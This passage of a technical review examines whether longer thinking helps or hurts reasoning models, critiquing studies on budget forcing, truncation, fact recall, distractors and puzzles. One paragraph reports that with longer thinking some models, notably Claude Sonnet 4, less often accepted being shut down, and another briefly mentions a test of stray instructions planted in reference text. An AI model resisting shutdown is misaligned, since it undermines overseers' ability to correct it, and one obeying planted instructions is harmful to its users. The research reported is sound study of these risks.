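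The GSM8K gain also looks too large to come from random variation in the model's answers alone. The model was already right 82.2% of the time, so to reach 87.3% that way, it would have had to get more than a quarter of its wrong answers right without losing any right ones. A more natural explanation is that it found and fixed some of its mistakes. Random variation also can't explain why gpt-oss-120b did so much better on AIME 2025 at high effort, since a model that is right 92.5% of the time gives nearly the same answer every time.

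The direct evidence for the account is the entropy of a model's answers, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary. After each "Wait", Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers, each continuing from the same trace. On GSM8K, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 while accuracy fell. The two larger models showed the same trend.

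Rising entropy fits the account, but entropy would also rise if hundreds of forced "Waits" disrupted a small model's reasoning. The last MATH-500 figure is an average entropy of 3, yet the model was still right 78.3% of the time at that length. Even if entropy is measured in bits, its wrong answers would have to be spread evenly over more than 1,000 different answers per question to produce that figure. The measure probably counts differences in wording as well as in the final answer.

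The entropy results suggest that a small model's output becomes less stable when the model has to continue long after it would have stopped, but they don't show that the first few hundred extra tokens were useless.

### Answers that flip

Average accuracy can stay at 50% because no answers changed, or because the model fixed ten answers and spoiled ten others. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to count both the fixed and the spoiled answers. They ran s1 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with budget forcing at a temperature of zero, using budgets from 500 to 16,000 thinking tokens in steps of 500. The main test was the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

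They report more flips from wrong to right than from right to wrong at small budgets, with the balance reversing near 7,000 tokens for the R1 model and near 5,000 for s1. These crossover points deserve little weight, because the counts behind them can't be right as described. For a starting budget of 1,000 tokens, they list 142 flips to a right answer and 31 to a wrong one. On any one problem, flips to right can outnumber flips to wrong by at most one, so the difference across 60 problems can't exceed 60, but the listed difference is 111.

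The counts also clash with the paper's own accuracy scores:

| Thinking tokens | R1 model on AIME (%) | s1 on AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

Accuracy kept rising until 12,000 tokens, so between 7,000 and 12,000 tokens more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The drop after that is about half a problem for the R1 model and one problem for s1, so both curves are better described as flat at the end. On GPQA Diamond, the R1 model's accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of five questions.

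The more useful part of the paper is its analysis of 80 cases in which R1 dropped a correct answer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. On one AIME counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had decided that it might have counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases it tried a different valid method but made a mistake carrying it out, and in the remaining 10 the text became repetitive and lost direction.

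### Cutting natural traces

In all of these experiments, the software inserted words into the trace that the model hadn't chosen, so those words, rather than the extra length, could have caused the harm. Zhou and colleagues checked this with 312 long traces that R1 wrote by itself, and accuracy fell with length in much the same way. But models write longer traces on harder questions, so accuracy on the longer ones would have been lower anyway.

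Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoided this problem by only shortening traces. They let six models write 92,448 traces without interference on 963 questions from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and three years of AIME. They then cut each trace about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. This shows how accuracy on the same question changes along a single trace.

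On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point where accuracy first reached its highest value. By the end of the trace, accuracy was 9.03 points below that value. Most of the later cuts showed no change at all. Waste and harm didn't go together, either:

| Test | Tokens after the best point (%) | Accuracy lost by the end (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
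| GPQA Diamond | 61.4 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9 | 12.4 |

The nine-point loss overstates the damage, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. If a model had an even chance of being right at every cut, more thinking would neither help nor hurt. But with 16 answers per cut and about 32 cuts, the best cut would show roughly 75% accuracy by luck alone, and the trace would seem to lose 25 points by the end. The effect is smaller when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

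Guan and colleagues' other results allow a rough correction. They calculated the best score possible if someone who knew the outcomes chose the stopping points. Full thinking scored 72.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single token limit for all 16 traces of a question and about 81% for the best stopping point for each trace. The shared limit is based on many more answers, so luck affects its score less. Part of the gap between 76% and 81% is the real advantage of treating each trace separately, but the true loss from thinking too long is probably nearer four points than nine.

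Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much bigger losses. They cut each trace at its line breaks and had the model answer at every cut. If Qwen3 had stopped at its first correct answer, it would have scored 91.7% instead of 58.3% on AIME 2025, and 77.9% instead of 55.8% on GPQA, the benchmark that includes GPQA Diamond. InternS1, another open reasoning model, would have scored 72.2% instead of 38.9% on AIME 2025 and 84.7% instead of 64.4% on GPQA.

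Finding that stopping point requires the answer key, and any lucky guess along the way counts as a solution. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck were the cause, multiple-choice questions should show more lost answers than open questions, and they found the reverse. That is a fair point, but the open questions also had much longer traces. Qwen3 averaged 372 steps on AIME, which gave it about three times as many chances to reach the right answer. The figures are best read as upper limits on the gain from better stopping.

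### Rules for stopping early

A usable stopping rule must work without access to the correct answers. Several exist, and so far they are better at saving tokens than at raising accuracy.

Caldarella and colleagues stopped models that reason about images once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two cut the trace to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%. An unchanged answer may still be wrong, and stopping early removes the later steps that would have corrected it.

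Zhou and colleagues combined three warning signs: words such as "wait" and "actually", changes in the intermediate answer, and falling confidence. Of the three, changes in the answer best predicted that the model was about to abandon a correct answer. Using these signs to decide when to stop kept 97% of the best accuracy with 60% of the tokens.

Guan and colleagues compared three published methods of limiting a model's thinking with the best possible result for each type, and all three fell short. The first method determines before the model starts whether it should think at all, the second sets a token limit for each question in advance, and the third stops the model when its token probabilities reach a threshold. Perfectly chosen limits for each question would match full thinking with 35% of the tokens, and perfectly chosen stopping points for each trace would match it with 14%.

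### The models in these studies

The largest model of stated size in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters. Guan and colleagues tested the most recent set of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both from 2025. Caldarella and colleagues list their language models in their results only as Qwen3 and InternS1, without sizes. None of the studies gives a clear result for a large recent model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Budget forcing requires control over the software that picks the tokens, which people don't have when they use those models through the developers' services.

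Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 13.4, 9.5 and 8.9 points from their peak to the end of the trace. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters lost 9.1 and 5.6. Five models from two families are too few to predict what a model many times larger would do.

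## Why are the longest answers so often wrong?

Even without budget forcing, a reasoning model's longest responses to a set of questions are usually wrong more often than its short ones. This may be because the model writes more on questions that are harder for it, in which case cutting the long responses short would lower accuracy. Some researchers instead take the pattern as proof that models think too long.

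### Correct answers are shorter

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared long and short answers to the same question. They tested DeepSeek-R1, three models distilled from it, Alibaba's QwQ, and LIMO, another open reasoning model. Each model answered each question five times at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, three years of AIME, and Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

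One study ranked the five answers to each question by length, then put the shortest answers in one group, the second-shortest in another, and so on. The longest group averaged about twice as many tokens as the shortest, but accuracy varied much less between the groups. No model got consistently better as its answers got longer, and on AIME and Omni-MATH accuracy sometimes fell.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the lengths of right and wrong answers to questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The correct answers were shorter on average for every model on every test. The gap was much larger for weaker models, such as QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter student, than for the full DeepSeek-R1.

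Their explanation is that the models are bad at revising their own work. The word "wait" becomes more frequent almost linearly as answers get longer, so a long answer is largely one in which the model kept going back over its work. To test whether this helps, they took finished AIME solutions, removed the final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue. They repeated this 40 times. They left out the full DeepSeek-R1 because of its cost.

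QwQ and the smallest student got steadily worse. The two larger students and LIMO improved for about ten rounds and then fluctuated. The share of answers that went from wrong to right stayed below 10% for every model. When the 32-billion-parameter student started with a wrong answer, it kept that answer 72% of the time.

This experiment shows that forced revision harms QwQ. It is weaker evidence about answers that were already long, because the model revised those without being forced to, perhaps in response to an error. The three models that improved did so mainly on their short solutions, which suggests that some answers were too short.

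### Hard questions take more tokens

In the Microsoft Research study *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task, usually with five runs per question. They concluded that an unusually long response can sometimes be a sign that the model is struggling. On this reading, the model's difficulty with the question leads to the long response.

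Their results on tasks with graded difficulty fit that reading. As problems got harder, reasoning models used more tokens and scored lower. When the task was scheduling meetings under constraints, token use kept rising with difficulty and accuracy held up fairly well. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, token use levelled off at around difficulty level 6 while accuracy dropped quickly.

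An invented test shows how misleading the raw pattern can be. Suppose it has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

| Questions | Tokens used | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy if cut at 2,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 40 | 10 |
| All | 6,000 | 65 | 50 |

The longest answers are often wrong because the model writes them for hard questions. Long answers are right 40% of the time and short ones 90% of the time, and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.52. But the extra 8,000 tokens make the model four times as likely to solve a hard question, and limiting it to 2,000 tokens would lower its overall score from 65% to 50%.

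The last column is the important one, and it can't be calculated from the other two. The observed lengths and scores would have been the same even if cutting short the answers to the hard questions had raised their accuracy to 60%.

This mistake still appears in recent work. *Know When to Stop* (2026) sorted responses into buckets by length, found that accuracy fell from each bucket to the next, and concluded that the additional computation in longer traces was "largely unproductive". But accuracy would fall with length in the invented test too.

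### Unlucky starts

Comparing several answers to the same question, as Zeng and colleagues did, removes differences in difficulty between questions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collecting 16 traces per question from each of ten models on 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 in GPQA Diamond. They subtracted the question's average length and correctness from each trace's values, and dropped questions that a model always or never got right. Longer traces were still less accurate for most models, especially on harder mathematics questions.

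But two attempts at the same question can go differently. Suppose a model starts with a good approach half the time, finishes in 3,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. The other half of the time, it starts with an approach that doesn't work, notices after 3,000 tokens, tries again and finishes at 9,000 tokens with a 40% chance of being right. Stopping these longer attempts at 3,000 tokens would reduce that chance to 5%.

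All the attempts are at the same question, yet the long answers are right half as often as the short ones. Accuracy is 60% when every attempt finishes and 42.5% when all are cut off at 3,000 tokens. A bad start made the trace both long and likely to fail, and the extra tokens recovered part of the lost accuracy.

Feng and colleagues have direct evidence that bad starts do this kind of damage. They took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b and had another model mark the branches that the trace had tried and abandoned. Then they had the original model continue, eight times per trace, either from just after an abandoned branch or from just before it. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

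| Model | Branch | Branch kept (%) | Branch removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First abandoned | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last abandoned | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | First abandoned | 28.1 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last abandoned | 16.5 | 27.3 |

The model does worse when its trace contains a failed attempt, even one it has abandoned, so some tokens in a long trace are harmful. A token limit would leave the failed attempt in place and take away the model's chance to recover from it.

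They also sampled 64 traces per question and picked the shortest, which beat a random pick for most models. They count this as causal evidence, but picking the shortest trace doesn't change any of the traces, so it only uses the correlation they had already found and doesn't show that length causes errors.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also tried to remove the effect of how a trace starts. They sampled 25 models many times on each question and paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched. Before the pairing, the correlation between length and accuracy for a small Qwen3 model was −0.25. Among same-plan pairs on MATH-500, the longer trace was 0.5 points less accurate across 13 independently trained reasoning models, though the margin of error just reached zero.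 For five students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer trace was 1.9 points more accurate.

Comparing only pairs with the same plan gives good evidence that wordiness alone doesn't make answers wrong. But it excludes the cases where a model used its extra tokens to try a new approach, and length may matter most in those cases.

Very short answers can be less accurate too. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) scaled each trace's length against the correct traces for the same question. On questions that a model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct trace and fell on both sides. The scaling itself may produce part of that peak. When a question has only two or three correct traces, they can't lie far from their own average, while wrong traces can.

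### Answers that hit the limit

Truncation also makes long thinking look worse than it is within a batch of answers. Traces that hit the token limit have the maximum length, and the benchmark marks them wrong.

Zeng and colleagues argue that their 32,000-token limit was not the main cause of their result, because raising the limit beyond 16,000 tokens did little for AIME accuracy. That suggests that most of the truncated answers would have been wrong anyway, but there may have been many of them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports truncation rates for other models at a limit of 32,768 tokens. They were below 1% on MATH-500, but between 6.8% and 11.4% on AIME for the four reasoning models. If 9% of all answers hit the limit, with at most one of the five for any question, they would make up 45% of the longest group. The real share would be lower,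 because truncated answers tend to cluster on the same hard questions.

When researchers compare a low token limit with a high one, truncation has the opposite effect and makes longer thinking look more useful than it is. Much of the gain at the higher limit comes from the model having enough tokens to state its answer. A model that had solved the problem at 1,000 tokens but was still checking its work at 2,000 would score zero at a limit of 2,000 and full marks at 4,000, although the extra tokens didn't help it solve the problem.

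### How the limit changes the ranking

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) measured how much the token limit matters. They ran four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond with seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, using greedy decoding, for 56,476 runs. The models were two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and two non-reasoning Llama models from Meta with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

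The best model depended on the limit:

| Test | Limit (tokens) | Best model (%) | Second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 70B (62.4) | gpt-oss-20b (48.6) |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b (94.9) | Qwen3 32B (91.7) |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 70B (63.3) | gpt-oss-20b (48.2) |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b (70.8) | Llama 70B (67.1) |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | Llama 8B (21.2) | Llama 70B (13.6) |
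| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b (51.0) | Llama 70B (50.0) |

The leads on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond at 4,096 tokens are small enough to be due to chance. The smallest model's lead on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens is stranger, because random guessing would score 25%. That model led because it finished more of its answers.

The token limits hurt Qwen3 most. Even at 4,096 tokens, it hit the limit on 59.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for the larger Llama. On the MATH-500 questions that all four models finished at that limit, Qwen3 came first with 86.7%. This comparison is also skewed, because the questions that every model finishes tend to be easy.

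The all-questions ranking is the right one for choosing a model to run under a tight token limit, but it is a poor guide to which model reasons best. Even the highest limit here is less than a sixth of the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI advises developers to reserve when starting out.

### Right at a low limit, wrong at a higher one

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that raising the token limit sometimes made a model lose a correct answer, which they call overthinking. The worst case was the smaller Llama on GPQA Diamond, where 25.8% of questions went from right to wrong at some higher limit. Excluding truncated runs lowered that figure to 19.1%, and lowered the figure for Qwen3 on GSM8K from 11.7% to 3.3%.

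Researchers found 1,193 pairs of runs in which a model finished with a correct answer at a lower limit and a wrong one at a higher limit. They take these pairs as proof that the effect is real.

The token limit can't have caused those losses, because it isn't part of the model's input and only cuts off text that runs too long. With greedy decoding, a model that finishes in 400 tokens under a limit of 512 should write the same 400 tokens under a limit of 4,096, so if the answer changed, something else changed between the runs.

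The servers are the most likely cause, since even greedy decoding can give different text from one run to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load, which determines how many requests a server processes together and therefore the order in which it adds and rounds numbers.

One request about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the software was rewritten so that server load no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses were identical.

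Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at temperature zero on eight multiple-choice tasks to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. On college mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 50% of the questions right in at least one run but only 4% right in all ten, so it got 46% of them right in some runs and wrong in others. On the other seven tasks, this share was between 2% and 16%. When they ran the same model on their own hardware, without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time.

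Guedes de Souza and Panisson's setup allowed even more variation, because they got the smaller Llama from three providers. That model accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs. Separate providers can't explain all the pairs, though, since the larger Llama came from a single provider and accounts for 297.

A little randomness is enough to produce their figures. If a model gets a question right half the time by chance, four finished runs in a row will include a step from right to wrong in 11 of the 16 possible sequences. If about 28% of the questions were like this, chance would produce the whole 19.1%. Chance would also explain why, after the correction for truncation, 86% to 94% of the affected questions were affected in only one of the four models. Guedes de Souza and Panisson take that as a sign that each model overthinks in its own way.

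Running each model seven times at the same limit and counting how often a right answer turned wrong would show how much of the effect is noise.

### What a sound test needs

To measure the effect of length on accuracy, the experimenter has to set the length without regard to how the trace is going. When the model stops on its own, length depends on the question's difficulty and the luck of the attempt, which also affect accuracy. Comparing naturally long and short traces therefore confounds length with both. Choosing a length limit at random before each run avoids this.

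Cutting a single trace at several points, as Guan and colleagues did, is even better because every answer then shares the same start. The model has to answer several times at each cut, otherwise truncation and lucky guesses distort the result. To measure how much an earlier stop would have helped, the experimenter should use half of the answers to choose the best cut and the other half to score it.

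Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, come close to this with newer models. They saved 15,377 traces by seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, on five multiple-choice tests. At each length limit, finished traces kept their answers, and for unfinished traces the model had to answer from what it had written so far.

| Limit (thinking tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
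|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 |
| 500 | 65.5 |
| 1,500 | 71.7 |
| 4,000 | 75.0 |
| 16,000 | 76.8 |
| 64,000 | 77.1 |

Average accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, with no sign of a fall. More thinking could still have lowered accuracy on some questions, and the tests had no open-ended questions.

Accuracy also depends on how the experimenter gets an answer from an unfinished trace. Wang and colleagues gave about the last 1,000 tokens of each cut trace to Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing any text. At the 1,500-token limit, Jev scored 75.8%, compared with 71.7% when the original model had to answer. Some of that lead comes from Jev's own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% from the questions alone.

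Cutting a trace only shortens it, so researchers have to use budget forcing or a higher effort setting to test whether a model would have done better by continuing past its own stopping point. Either method may change more than the trace's length.

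## On which tasks does longer thinking fail to help?

Longer thinking helps little on questions that depend on a fact the model never learned, and on many questions about images. It also adds little on easy questions, because the model already gets nearly all of them right. In 2025 tests, it made several models worse at simple questions padded with irrelevant detail, and it did not enable models to solve long puzzles. The results on images and easy questions include 2026 models. Most of the other results come from models that have since been replaced, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

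### Recalling facts

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on benchmark questions they had to answer from memory, without a search tool. SimpleQA questions are about single obscure facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric questions are closer to what people type into a search engine. FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, require several facts.

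They raised the effort setting on models from OpenAI and xAI, raised the token budget on Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and added "Wait" to the traces of open models. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Accuracy here is the share of all questions a model got right, and the hallucination rate is the share it got wrong, so a model can lower its hallucination rate just by declining more questions.

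At the highest effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens as at the lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, then nothing between medium and high, although they wrote more than twice as many thinking tokens. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b gained 55 points on AIME 2025 between low and high effort.

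Gemini 2.5 was the main exception. Raising its thinking budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens added more than six points on SimpleQA, but a further increase to 2,048 added nothing. Most of the gain came from letting the model finish, since with the smallest budgets it often ran out of tokens while still trying to recall the answer and then declined to respond.

Wrong answers often became more common with more thinking. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's rate fell by 4.4 points, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped being wrong, it declined the question instead of answering correctly.

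Zhao and colleagues also argue that long thinking leads to confirmation bias. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details until it was "fairly sure". They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long. If the traces on these questions grew by the same factor, the model reached the wrong answer later at high effort, after about three times as many tokens.

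### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

A model's knowledge is in its weights, which stay fixed while it writes. Every token of the trace comes from those weights and the question, so the trace can't contain information about the answer that was in neither. Zhao and colleagues state this as an inequality:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

A is the correct answer, M is the trained model and R is its final response. I(A; R) is the mutual information, the number of bits that R reveals about A. The question itself is held fixed, and the answer is an arbitrary fact, meaning that nothing in the question hints at it. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then puts a floor under the error rate:

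error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appeared in the training data. There are 365 possible answers and the model has zero bits about them, so it will be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. (The floor is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.)

Under the inequality, thinking can recover only information the model already holds. That doesn't imply that a short trace recovers all of it, so the inequality alone can't explain o4-mini's flat scores. The model might have stored more of the answers but failed to retrieve them at any effort level.

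Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often that happens. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, could complete the original passage or answer a question placed right after it. They then asked about each fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions, for example where Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show there.

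GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't reliably answer questions about 26% to 34% of them. Thinking reduced that share to 11% or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, thinking helped them answer questions about 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

These results fit with the flat curves because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking at all. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison too, using each model's shortest thinking mode:

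| Model | SimpleQA, no thinking (%) | SimpleQA, brief thinking (%) | FRAMES, no thinking (%) | FRAMES, brief thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

GPT-5's gain on FRAMES comes partly from answering more questions, since it declined 75% of them without thinking. Even so, a few hundred tokens of thinking clearly help most of these models recall facts, and thousands more add little. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on SimpleQA, probably because a model with 8 billion parameters has stored few facts this obscure.

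In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. The benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens and shrank at 4,096 and beyond. Real traces did better than filler because they contained related facts, but traces with an invented fact were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

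A search tool removes the limit because the model can look up facts it never stored. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions whose answers are hard to find. With search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

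The newest models in these recall studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-5.5, gave more verifiable references when set to think harder. Citing a real work depends partly on recall, so more effort may help recall in that model, but this test was not a rerun of SimpleQA at several effort levels.

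### Simple questions with misleading detail

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which models become less accurate as they think longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). They tested nine models and controlled the length of thinking by giving a token budget in the prompt or, for OpenAI's models, by changing the effort setting.

Their simplest task says that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities or snippets of Python code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Another task gives details of a student's life, such as hours of study, sleep and stress, and asks for the student's grade. The hardest is a set of 200 zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines who has which job, house or pet. These are the results for three of the models as they thought for longer:

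| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probability sentences | fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | stable | no clear fall |
| Counting, with Python code | fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | improved | no clear change |
| Predicting grades | got worse | no clear trend | got worse |
| Zebra puzzles | rose, fell, then recovered | no clear trend, but improved on the largest | got worse |

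Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on the counting task because, in its longer traces, it kept trying to use the irrelevant sentences. In the grades task, its short answers relied mainly on study hours, which correlate at 0.73 with the real grades. With longer thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predict grades poorly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse at predicting grades, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 got better. When the prompt included 8 or 16 example students with their grades, the trend mostly disappeared.

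OpenAI's o3 ignored irrelevant sentences but had trouble with questions that resembled well-known problems. One question describes a room of people in which two probably share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 often tried to solve the paradox. It did better when the prompt contained more distracting sentences, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

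Gema and colleagues also asked the models about being shut down. With longer thinking, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Answers to most of their other safety questions showed no clear trend.

The instructions may explain part of the damage. The prompt for Claude, which Zhao and colleagues reused, instructed the model to use all of its thinking tokens. A model that has to write thousands of tokens about an apple and an orange will run out of relevant things to write, much like the small model that lost 12 points on GSM8K when the software forced it to continue.

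To check this, Gema and colleagues also ran the models without a set length and ranked five answers per question by length, as Zeng and colleagues did. The declines were often bigger. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractors, and all three models in the table got worse on zebra puzzles. But ranking by length can't rule out that distraction caused both the extra length and the errors.

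*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking test on other benchmarks. Without distractors, the longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on two others. With distractors that closely resembled relevant text, they were worse on every benchmark and for every model. These results extend the pattern to more realistic tasks but have the same weakness.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. The test puts stray instructions in the reference text to see whether a model follows them. Thinking hurt the ordinary models with up to about 32 billion parameters and helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the smallest of the three has 30 billion parameters. All of these models are from 2025, so it's unclear whether distractors still hurt the strongest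 models when they think longer.

### Puzzles of rising size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles because a researcher can make them harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one, so the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

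The researchers, who worked at Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They found three regimes:

- On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better, with fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better, and their lead grew with difficulty.
- On large puzzles, all the models scored close to zero.

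On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The thinking models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had mostly measured how much text a model would write. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit runs out at 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped earlier, saying they would leave out the remaining moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

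Long outputs can also produce a sudden collapse without any failure of understanding. Suppose a model makes one mistake per thousand tokens on average and a single mistake spoils the answer:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004 |

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that output limits can't be the cause, because the models fail well before reaching them. With 8 disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Removing randomness also didn't help. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 8-disk puzzles at temperature zero, but 18.2% of them with normal sampling.

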